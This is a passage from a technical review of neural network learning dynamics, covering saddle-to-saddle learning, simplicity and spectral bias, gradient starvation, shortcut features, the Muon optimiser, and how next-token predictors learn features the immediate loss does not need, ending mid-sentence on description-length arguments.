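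They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The correlations between inputs and right answers then split into separate patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. A pattern's strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. For suitable starting weights the patterns don't interfere, so we can follow one at a time. Let $p$ be its weight into the hidden layer and $q$ its weight out. The network's own version of the pattern has strength $a = pq$, and its share of the loss is $\tfrac12(s-a)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

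$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q(s - pq), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p(s - pq),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. If $p$ and $q$ start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (p^2 + q^2)(s - a) = 2a(s - a).$$

The factor $s - a$ is the remaining error. The factor $2a$ comes from the second layer, and it means that almost nothing happens while $a$ is near zero, however large the error. Growth then speeds up and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the pattern reaches half its strength at

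$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s - a_0}{a_0}.$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its strength after about $1.04\tau$, and a pattern of strength 1 after about $3.45\tau$. A single layer of weights, which starts from zero here, follows $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$, and every pattern reaches half its strength at $0.69\tau$. The table gives the share of each pattern that the network has learned.

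| Time | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\tau$ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| $2\tau$ | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| $3\tau$ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

If training stopped at $2\tau$, the two-layer network would have learned all of the strong pattern and a twentieth of the weak one. In the earlier cow and camel example, a single-layer network favoured the background only when that input was larger. Here the inputs are the same size, and the order of learning comes from having two layers.

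The strongest pattern need not be shallow. Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* gives an example with four living things and seven properties. All four grow, two move, two have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying or having petals. If each thing has its own input, the data contain a pattern of strength $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ for the average of all four, one of strength $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ for the difference between animals and plants, and two of strength 1 for the differences within each pair. Starting from $a_0 = 0.001$, the patterns reach half strength at $1.49\tau$, $2.15\tau$ and $3.45\tau$ respectively. The network therefore learns the general structure before the details, separating animals from plants well before it separates the animal that flies from the one that swims.

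Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties, arranged in a five-level tree. The formula fitted a linear network with small random starting weights reasonably well. It also fitted a network with a non-linear step, though they warn that this second match probably depends on the task. They also worked out that a hidden layer eventually learns all the patterns if it has enough units, and otherwise ends up with only the strongest ones.

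### From one plateau to the next

When $p$ and $q$ are both zero, neither changes, even though the loss could fall if both grew together. A point where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down is called a saddle. Gradient descent moves very slowly near a saddle, so the loss stays almost level for a while and then drops quickly.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, argue that many networks learn by moving from one saddle to another. If you train a network with one hidden unit until it can improve no further, then add a second unit whose weights are all zero, the output stays the same and the gradient is typically zero for every weight, so the best one-unit network is a stationary point of the two-unit network. The same construction works for the filters of a convolutional network and the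 attention heads of a transformer. They also show that two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.

In this account, a simple function is one the network can express with few units. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, computes a function made of straight pieces, and the number of bends increases during training. A linear network learns patterns in order of strength, starting with the strongest. If its weights start at size $\epsilon$, then by the time those for the strongest pattern have grown to ordinary size, those for the second strongest are only around $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the two patterns. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and strengths of 4 and 1, this is about 0.006.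 With strengths of 4 and 3.5 it is 0.42, so the network learns the two patterns largely together.

In a simplified form of attention, the order of learning depends on the starting weights instead. A head that happens to start slightly ahead outgrows the rest, and the network learns one head at a time.

The results about resting points and identical units cover all these designs, but Zhang and colleagues worked out the movement between saddles in detail only for two-layer networks, and partly by heuristic argument. The same designs can also train smoothly rather than in stages if their starting weights are larger. For ReLU networks with many layers, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that a single direction dominates the weights of the later layers along the fastest route away from the first saddle. They conjecture that such a network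 goes on to visit a series of saddles.

This account is also hard to apply to shortcuts, because a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels with one score has a single output, and the correlations between its inputs and that output form only one pattern. The equation for $a$ then gives no reason for the network to learn background and shape at different times. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) found a similar result for networks with many layers and smooth non-linear activations. With one output, all the features that make up the target leave the first saddle together, in proportions fixed by the data. Their theory requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs. Features without such a correlation add nothing to this first stage, and they include many of the harder features in the experiments below.

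### Smooth functions first

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ when an input $x$ is near 0 and $-1$ when $x$ is near $-1$ or $1$, with the two outer values equally common. The average of $yx$ is zero, so $x$ doesn't help a weighted sum predict the label, even though $x$ determines the label completely. To use $x$, a network has to learn a function with at least one bend. If the labels alternate across more bands of $x$, the function needs more bends, and its output has to change sign more often as $x$ increases.

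Networks tend to fit slowly varying functions of their inputs before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman and colleagues described this in 2019 as spectral bias, after the spectrum of frequencies that make up a function. Frequency can also refer to variation within a picture. Gradual shading across a photograph is low-frequency, and the weave of a cloth is high-frequency. The two senses of frequency are separate, because a network's output could depend in a simple way on a fine texture.

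Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, break images down into waves. The amplitudes measure how strong each wave is and reflect correlations between pairs of pixels. The phases determine how the waves line up, and therefore where edges fall. Simple networks trained to classify images relied on amplitudes first and used phases later. The spectrum of natural images, in which low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, could also greatly speed up the learning of phases, even when the spectrum itself didn't help with classification. The features a network learns late therefore depend partly on statistics unrelated to the labels.

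*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this preference for low frequencies lowers accuracy even on ordinary test images. The researchers took images in which fine texture matters, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test sets, and trained networks from scratch. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on test images of the same kind as the training images, and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the gain was only 0.6%.

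Removing frequencies can't add information, so the networks had access to the fine texture from the start, but they did worse when the coarse shading was also present. These gains may be slightly inflated, because the main results are accuracies on validation images and the researchers tried many cut-off points, but a gain of 10% is too large for that to explain.

### How a fitted shortcut starves other features

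The two-layer linear network learns weak patterns late, but it does learn them, because the error from each pattern remains until the network has learned that pattern. Features that predict the same label, however, share one error. Once the network has used an easy feature to remove most of that error, little is left to train the others.

With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = yz$ is the margin by which the score favours the right answer, the signal that an example sends back to the weights has size

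$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once an easy feature has produced a large margin, the example therefore contributes little gradient for learning the remaining features. Pezeshki and colleagues called this effect gradient starvation in 2021.

A small network shows how severe it can be. Give each of two features its own pair of equal weights, and let both features match the label in every example, with the easy one entering as a number four times as large. If $a_e$ and $a_h$ are the products of the weights for the easy and the hard feature, the margin is $m = 4a_e + a_h$, and gradient descent gives

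$$\tau\frac{da_e}{dt} = 8g\,a_e, \qquad \tau\frac{da_h}{dt} = 2g\,a_h.$$

Gradient descent could learn the hard feature if it were the only one, but with both present, $a_e$ grows sixteenfold whenever $a_h$ doubles. If both start at 0.001, the margin reaches 5 when $a_e$ is about 1.25, or 1,250 times its starting value. By then $a_h$ has grown only by a factor of the fourth root of 1,250, to about 0.006, and contributes about a thousandth of the margin. Going from a margin of 5 to 10 takes nearly fifty times as long as reaching 5 did, and raises $a_h$ only to 0.007.

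An example in which the easy feature points the wrong way still produces a large signal. If the feature gives it a margin of $-5$, the signal is 0.993, as much as 148 examples with a margin of 5 produce together. This may be why Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the distinction between cars and trucks from their networks only when the training data included some such examples.

### Digits joined to objects

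Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, designed datasets to test how far this goes. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature. A single straight cut is simplest, while a feature whose labels alternate across five bands needs four pieces. Their artificial data had 50 features of this kind, mixed by a random rotation so that no single input number carried any one feature.

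They also made two-part images, like those Kirichenko and colleagues later used, by placing handwritten digits above photographs. A 0 always had a car below it, and a 1 always had a truck.

To measure which features a network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced one feature in each test example with the same feature from a randomly chosen example. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends on that feature. If accuracy stays the same when they scramble all the other features, the network uses none of those. By this test, networks trained on the joined images depended entirely on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could tell cars from trucks about 95% of the time. Networks trained on the artificial data also relied only on the simplest feature when every feature perfectly predicted the label. Two common remedies, combining several networks and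 training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did not fix the problem.

Training for longer doesn't seem to help either. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that on images that join a digit with an object, accuracy on mismatched pairs did not improve late in training. It suggests that learning the digit may even erase some of the information about the object that random starting weights happen to preserve.

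In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got a network to use the vehicles, six years after the original experiment. The result of his first round of ordinary training, on a four-layer network, matched that of Shah and colleagues. Swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed almost nothing.

He then retrained the network from fresh weights, blocking it from using the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices. Each further round blocked three more. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were clearly detectors for zero and one. In later rounds, the network relied on increasingly fine curves in the digits. Eventually it began to use the vehicles, and swapping them produced an error rate above 60%. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell at the same time, because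 vehicles are harder to classify.

So the network can learn the vehicles from the joined images, but only after someone has removed the easier solutions. The original finding about ordinary training still holds, but neither the data nor the size of the network explains it.

Yunis also tested whether the middle layers encoded the vehicles. Probes classified them correctly 65.1% of the time in networks from early rounds and 69.3% in networks from late ones. That gain of 4.2 points is only slightly more than the spread of 3.9 points within the late group. He notes that both accuracies are probably high because the probe was nearly as powerful as the network, so the 65% is weak evidence that ordinary training had encoded the vehicles without using them.

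Blocking directions did not work as well with larger image classifiers. Yunis combined the features of ten networks and fitted a simple classifier to them for a related task. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% when the ten networks differed only in their random starting weights. He thinks the blocked networks found the same features again in a different arrangement. A single network four times as wide reached only 25.1%, so one training run missed features that other runs found, even with more weights.

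### How well a feature predicts, and how easy it is to extract

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Both affect which features gradient descent learns, whereas a learner that optimized only for accuracy would rank features by predictivity.

The small network above shows how a feature's size trades off against its reliability. Suppose the easy feature matches the label in only 90% of examples. The average of the label times the feature falls from 1 to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Because the feature is still four times as large, its weights, relative to their size, at first grow 3.2 times as fast as those of the perfect feature, so the network learns the less reliable feature first. But that feature's growth stops at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the signal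 from the examples it gets wrong balances the signal from the rest. The perfect feature then still receives an average signal of 0.18, more than a third of the initial 0.5, and will eventually take over.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which complex features always predicted the label. The simplest feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. The networks still relied on the simplest feature alone. One likely reason is that the complex features, which were banded, had no linear correlation with the label. A large network may also memorise the few examples that the simplest feature gets wrong, which removes the remaining training signal for learning the complex ones.

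The low-frequency results are a similar case in real photographs, where coarse shading was more available and fine texture was more predictive. But removing frequencies changes both how available a feature is and how well it predicts. A cleaner test would make a feature easier to extract without changing how well it predicts, and a recent study of training methods includes such a test.

### When the optimiser removes the order

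An optimiser is the rule that turns the calculated slopes into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope. In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is used, which estimates the slopes from small random batches of examples. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the update to each weight matrix as a sum of separate directions and makes them all approximately the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that Muon learns much faster than earlier methods and that DeepSeek used it to train its V4 model.

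With equal steps, the weights $p$ and $q$ of every pattern in the two-layer network grow at the same constant speed until the pattern is complete. Starting from near zero, $a = t^2$ in suitable units of time, so a pattern of strength 1 is complete at time 1 and a pattern of strength 4 at time 2. At time 1, both have reached a strength of 1, which is all of the weak pattern and a quarter of the strong one. The long wait near the saddle disappears, and the network no longer learns strong patterns before weak ones. Dragutinović and colleagues show that the simplified attention network also stops learning in order when trained with spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that trains all the heads at once.

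They tested the consequences on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image in a position that indicated the digit. Both the pixel and the handwriting perfectly predicted the label. Networks trained by SGD relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than those trained with Muon. When the pixel and the handwriting indicated different digits, the final SGD network tended to classify the image by the handwriting, and the Muon network by the pixel.

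The handwriting influenced early learning more than the single pixel, which makes up a tiny part of the image, although a person would probably call the pixel the simpler feature. Making the pixel brighter raised its availability without changing its predictivity. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was dim, but Muon reached the higher peak when it was bright, because SGD then learned the pixel first. Each peak is the highest accuracy reached during a training run, and a developer could identify that point only with test images that lack the pixel.

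Two other experiments concern rules that many cases share. In the first, a linear network translated four numbers into four output vectors. Seven input encodings and seven output channels were connected through one hidden layer, and training covered 14 of the 49 input-output combinations. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the other 35. Its hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the task requires, while the network trained with spectral gradient descent used many more. A plausible explanation is that the shared rule appears in every combination and so forms the strongest patterns in the data. Gradient descent learns those patterns first, which leaves no error that it could reduce by learning rules for particular combinations.

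The second experiment trained a small transformer to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. A skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of $-2$ runs the other way. The training data contained skips of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ and $-3$. With SGD, the transformer handled the missing skip of $-2$ almost as well as the skip of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on the missing skip. Presenting the training data in a planned order did not solve the problem, but making the weights learn in a set order helped.

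The same learning order that made SGD networks rely on a bright pixel therefore led them to a shared rule in these tasks. Whether this order helps or harms depends on whether the strongest patterns in the data belong to the deep structure or to a shortcut. Learning everything at once also does not guarantee that a network will find hard features. Yunis trained a network on the joined images with Muon, and it still ignored the vehicles. Muon enlarges the weak directions in an update, but it can't use a feature that the update does not yet contain.

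These comparisons come from small models and invented tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what Muon does at large scale. Developers have long trained most large networks with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and plain SGD becomes unstable in networks that large. The exact calculations of which features are learned first therefore describe a training method that developers of the largest models do not use.

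## Why networks also learn features the immediate loss does not need

In a network trained to predict the next move in Othello, probes recover the colours of discs better than chance even when those discs have no effect on which moves are legal. A feature that removes none of the remaining error at one position should receive almost no training signal from that position, but it can still develop because it is useful at another. The loss for a sequence is the sum of the losses for the predictions at each position, and all of them adjust the same weights.

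### Three routes to one feature

A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in a sequence and updates it layer by layer. The activations at a position help to predict the next token, and attention heads at later positions can also read them to help with later predictions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) splits the gradient at each position into one part for each use.

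Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third part, which exists because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Let $r$ be the activations at position $i$ after some layer, and let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with $r$ treated as a constant, so that no training signal passes back through it. Then

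$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next token. Pre-caching comes from later predictions that use $r$ through attention. Circuit sharing covers all the signal that bypasses $r$, which arises because other positions train the same weights that compute $r$. The equation always holds, because the subtracted terms cancel against the last sum, so it leaves open how large each part is.

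In a small example, two positions both receive the input 1 and multiply it by the same weight $w$, so their activations are $r_1 = r_2 = w$. The prediction at position 1 does not depend on $r_1$. The prediction at position 2 is $r_2 + 0.5\,r_1 = 1.5w$, its target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If $w = 0.1$, the error is $-0.85$. The gradient for $w$ then has a direct part of 0, a pre-cached part of $0.5 \times -0.85 = -0.425$ and a shared part of $-0.85$. A step of size 0.1 raises $w$ to about 0.23, so $r_1$ more than doubles even though the prediction at position 1 does not use it.

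### The most frequent token so far

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on an invented task with three letters. The first ten letters of each sequence are random, and the next ten all repeat the most common of those letters, with ties broken at random. After CABAACABCA, for example, the next ten letters are all A. During the random half, no rule can predict the next letter more than a third of the time, so tracking the most common letter doesn't help with prediction until the tenth position.

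A small transformer can solve this task with an attention head that averages over all the letters so far. The same head runs at every position, so the weights that produce the answer at position ten also compute the most common letter at position four. To test this, the researchers blocked pre-caching and sharing, separately and together. They blocked pre-caching with "myopic" training, which Wu, Morris and Levine introduced in 2024 and which stops the signal from later losses at the attention step. They blocked sharing by giving the first ten positions their own weights. Probes for the most common letter did worst during the random half when both routes were blocked, and improved when either was restored.

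They also measured each route's contribution to a normal training run. They trained a model, fitted a probe with weights $v$ to the finished version, and then repeated the run with the same random seed and the same order of examples. At each step they compared the probe's reading in the current model with its reading in the finished one,

$$R = \tfrac12\left(v \cdot r_{\text{now}} - v \cdot r_{\text{final}}\right)^2,$$

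and calculated how much each part of the update reduced $R$. The total over all steps is that route's influence on the feature. On this task, sharing had most of the influence during the random half, and direct learning took over at the tenth position.

Models need pre-caching to solve a harder version of the task, in which the second half repeats the letter that most often came right after an A in the random first half. The obvious method is to mark each letter that follows an A and then count the marked letters. The marks don't help predict the next letter in the first half and are useful only at later positions. Myopic models gave the right first answer 76% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% for models with pre-caching. Using separate weights for the two halves did not hurt performance. But no route clearly dominated in the ordinary model, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that it had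 found a less robust shortcut instead of the two-step method.

### Discs that do not affect the next move

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on random Othello games and measured influence for the 16 central squares. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change which moves are legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each route.

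| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the influences of sharing and pre-caching are positive. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, sharing contributes three to four times as much as pre-caching. This is probably because a disc that has no effect on the current move affects the legal moves at many other points in a game, and the weights that compute its colour at those points are used at every move.

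Probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer. This helps explain why the Othello models of Vafa and colleagues tended to treat different boards alike when the legal moves were the same. Such boards differ in squares that receive no direct training signal at that moment.

These figures come from a single training run, so the intervals can't show how much another run would differ. The influences also varied a lot from move to move. Myopic Othello models provide separate evidence. Their training was less stable, they never predicted moves as well, and probes recovered much less of the board. Pre-caching therefore seems to matter more than its small measured influence suggests. The two methods measure different things, because attribution adds up small steps in a normal run, while blocking a route changes everything the model learns afterwards.

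### Stories and a larger language model

Blocking pre-caching also hurt small language models trained on simple children's stories. Their average loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 27 tokens instead of about 13. But Rofin and colleagues found that probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well in both kinds of model. Knowing that the current word is an adjective helps predict the next word, so the immediate loss is enough to train that feature.

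Only one of the tested features came more from pre-caching than from direct learning, and only in the two middle layers. This feature was a token's position in the full story, from which the model received a 64-token extract. It can hardly explain the 0.76 gap in loss. The myopic models may have lacked methods that need two attention steps, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what followed it, but the experiment did not test for these.

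Repeating the training of a large model just to measure influence would cost too much. For Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights that Google released in 2024, the researchers worked from the finished network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in this case 16,384. They removed one feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the predicted probabilities for each later token $j$. The ratio

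$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high if the feature mainly affects later predictions and low if it mainly affects the next one.

Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of $Q$. A feature for class and method definitions had a $Q$ of more than 13,000, and one for web-page code that refers to scripts had a $Q$ of 0.002. When the researchers strengthened features with a high $Q$, Gemma wrote more code and punctuation. Programs often require a reader to keep track of something until much later, which would explain the high values.

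The measure has several limits. It describes the finished model, not its training history, and the mathematical link between the two assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly. It leaves out circuit sharing, which had the largest influence on the useless Othello squares. A very high $Q$ can also result from a near-zero effect on the next token and only a modest effect later on.

Pre-caching also differs from predicting several tokens ahead. The researchers fitted a linear predictor of tokens up to five positions ahead, and features with a high $Q$ contributed less to it than other features did. They take this as strong evidence that later tokens can be predicted from activations mainly because nearby tokens depend on similar features. However, the evidence is correlational and covers only information that a linear predictor can extract.

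### What a minimal next-token loss guarantees

The three routes show how later tokens can shape earlier activations, but not how much long-range structure a model must capture to reach a low loss. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result about this for recurrent networks.

A distinguisher is a small program that reads the text so far and the next $k$ tokens, and returns 1 or 0. It might return 1 whenever a bracket fails to close or a sum is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between its average output on the model's continuations and on the real ones. Suppose a model has the lowest next-token loss of any recurrent network within certain limits on size. The theorem states that, for most choices of those limits, no distinguisher below a chosen size and running time has an advantage greater than a chosen $\epsilon$.

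The proof shows how to turn any successful distinguisher into a better model. If the distinguisher's advantage is $\alpha$, multiplying the probability of every continuation it marks by $e^{-\alpha}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. For example, if a model breaks some rule in 30% of its ten-token continuations and real text never does, then $\alpha = 0.3$, and the adjustment raises the share of correct continuations from 70% to 75.9%. The loss on real text falls by $\ln(0.759/0.7) \approx 0.081$ over ten tokens, or 0.008 per token, which is more than the guaranteed 0.00225.

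A slightly larger recurrent network can carry out the adjusted calculation. If the extra size lowers the minimum loss by no more than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no distinguisher can have an advantage above $\epsilon$. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop by more than that amount only a limited number of times. A network size picked at random from a wide enough range therefore works at least 90% of the time, without anyone having to know the distinguisher in advance. The required size depends on $k$, $\epsilon$ and the size of the distinguisher, but not on the length of the documents.

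This supports the view that good prediction requires structure, but only for a model that has reached the minimum loss. Gradient descent may stop short of it, and even a small excess loss weakens the guarantee. Cao and Vempala also show that if a model's loss is $\delta$ per token above the lowest possible for its source, the advantage over $k$ tokens is at most $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$. For this bound to guarantee an advantage of no more than 0.1 over ten tokens, $\delta$ must be at most 0.002. By comparison, blocking pre-caching raised the story models' loss by 0.76.

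The theorem also assumes that the true average loss over the text source is available, and it leaves open how many examples a real training run would need. The network's running time may grow exponentially with $k$, which seems unavoidable for some tasks. For example, a program can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding the factors is believed to be infeasible. Finally, the advantage is an average over text from the training source, so a model that always fails after an opening found in one text in a thousand gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most 0.001 from that fault. The theorem does not cover other kinds of text or the network's internal activity.

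### Leftover features in image classifiers

An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, so it cannot learn features by pre-caching them for later predictions. It can still contain features its task does not require, partly because they were there before training began.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to name one of these properties and fitted probes for all three. Probes on the upper layers of untrained networks, which have random weights, also identified each property better than chance, and identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Random weights scramble a picture but preserve some of the differences between pictures. Training made the relevant property easier to decode and the irrelevant ones harder, though probes still identified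 the irrelevant ones better than chance. A successful probe on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature, unless the same probe does worse on an untrained network.

Networks were also trained on pictures in which two properties each identified the label. When these were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. Training favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest of the three for probes to decode from networks with random weights, and texture the hardest. Training can thus weaken a feature that predicts the label perfectly if another equally predictive feature is easier to decode.

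### Refitting the last layer

If a feature survives, a developer may be able to recover it with little retraining. The bird classifiers of Kirichenko and colleagues relied on scenery but had also learned good bird features. The proposed remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of pictures in which birds and scenery vary independently. These networks' scores were approximately the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the scenery alone, so a new last layer could plausibly reduce the scenery's contribution without harming the bird's.

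Kirichenko and colleagues report that, on pictures that joined digits to objects, the new classifier almost matched a network trained on the objects alone when the digit contradicted the label in 1% or 5% of the training pictures.

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same experiment. When the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time, refitting gave 94% accuracy on clothing and 81% on vehicles, compared with 97% and 90% for direct training. They attribute the gaps of three and nine points to features the first round of training failed to learn, and argue that fine-tuning on limited data can rarely recover them. Some of the gap may instead come from the small set of pictures used to fit the new layer.

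Their theoretical example has two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and four kinds of input. The points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have the label $+1$, and $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have the label $-1$. No straight line separates the labels, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. If that point is $(-1,0)$, the rule "$\varphi_1 > 0.5$" gets the other three right without using $\varphi_2$. A network that tends to keep as few features as possible will then drop $\varphi_2$.

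Now suppose a new task consists of $(0,1)$ half the time and $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ a quarter of the time each. A linear classifier could get everything right with $\varphi_2$, but at best 75% with $\varphi_1$ alone, even though the original training data contained all three points. A non-linear classifier would still succeed with $\varphi_1$, because its absolute value is 1 for every positive point and 0 for every negative one. The example therefore shows that a feature can become unavailable to a new last layer, but does not show that it is permanently lost. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to fine-tuning all the layers, but only where the weights stay close to their starting values.

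Their best evidence comes from ordinary photographs. They combined the features of four networks trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. A new last layer trained on those features reached 46.6% accuracy at naming species in another collection, compared with 37.3% for a single network of the same total size. On ImageNet itself, the difference was only 0.6 points. As in Yunis's experiments, each network lacked features that others had learned, and here the missing features barely affected performance on the original task. Five networks trained briefly also did better on the new collection than one trained for longer than all five together (46.2% compared with 33.7%). These comparisons again retrained only the last layer, so they do not show whether full retraining on enough new data would supply the missing features.

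### What decides whether a feature survives

A network needs a training signal to learn a new feature, while a feature it already has only needs to survive training. Pretraining on ImageNet gives a bird classifier useful features before it trains on images with misleading backgrounds. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to tell cars from trucks while an easy digit removes most of the loss, so it depends on exceptions, where the digit doesn't match the label, for continued training signal. Exceptions mattered less for clothing, which is easier to learn than vehicles.

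Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much a new last layer can reduce the errors caused by a shortcut. They trained one copy of a network on pictures with a shortcut and another on the same pictures without it. They also trained new copies of the later layers on clean pictures, using the earlier layers from the network trained with the shortcut. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, when nearly every training picture contained the shortcut, replacing only the last layer with one trained on clean pictures removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors.

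For one network on the bird pictures, the error rate was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after training with matching scenery. A clean last layer removed 67% of the difference, leaving an error rate of about 7.4%. Most of the remaining damage was in the layers just before the last one. Refitting the last layer therefore fixed much of the problem but not all of it, which is consistent with both the optimistic and the pessimistic account.

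A more reliable shortcut caused more damage that a new last layer could not repair, which seems consistent with the importance of exceptions. In a small vision transformer with a digit printed over each picture, Tsoy and Konstantinov increased the proportion of altered pictures from 15 in 16 to 127 in 128. The total damage rose from 5.2 to 14.1 percentage points. The last layer's share of it rose from 64% to 81%, but the part that a new last layer could not repair also grew, from about 1.9 to 2.7 points.

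### Equal importance, unequal shares

Features that survive and that the network uses can still be hard to find. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output.

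The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, and its share kept growing after the network had mastered that feature, especially while performance on the hard one was improving fastest. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

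A network can use two features equally even when one accounts for much more of the variance in its hidden units. Suppose one hidden unit is $3e$ and another is $h$, where $e$ and $h$ are independent and equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. Their variances are 9 and 1, so $e$ accounts for 90% of the total variance and $h$ for 10%. Output weights of $1/3$ and $1$ still recover both features equally well.

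Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Lampinen and colleagues think the remaining gap arises partly because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways and spread it over several patterns of activity. When they trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of examples also had smaller shares than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This may be partly because a feature present in 10% of examples has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, compared with 0.25 for one present in half.

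Researchers who look only at the strongest patterns in a network's activity can therefore miss a feature that the network computes perfectly. This weakens Kumar and colleagues' check for symmetry, which examined the skull network's strongest combinations of units. A feature that accounts for a small share of the activity would not appear there.

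## When a general rule replaces memorised cases or a shortcut

A network that fits its training data with stored cases or a shortcut may switch to a general rule when it gets more data or trains for much longer. One explanation is based on how much information each solution takes to write down.

### The price of a rule

Suppose two people have the same photographs, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. She can send a rule, followed by the corrections that the rule needs. The length of this two-part code is

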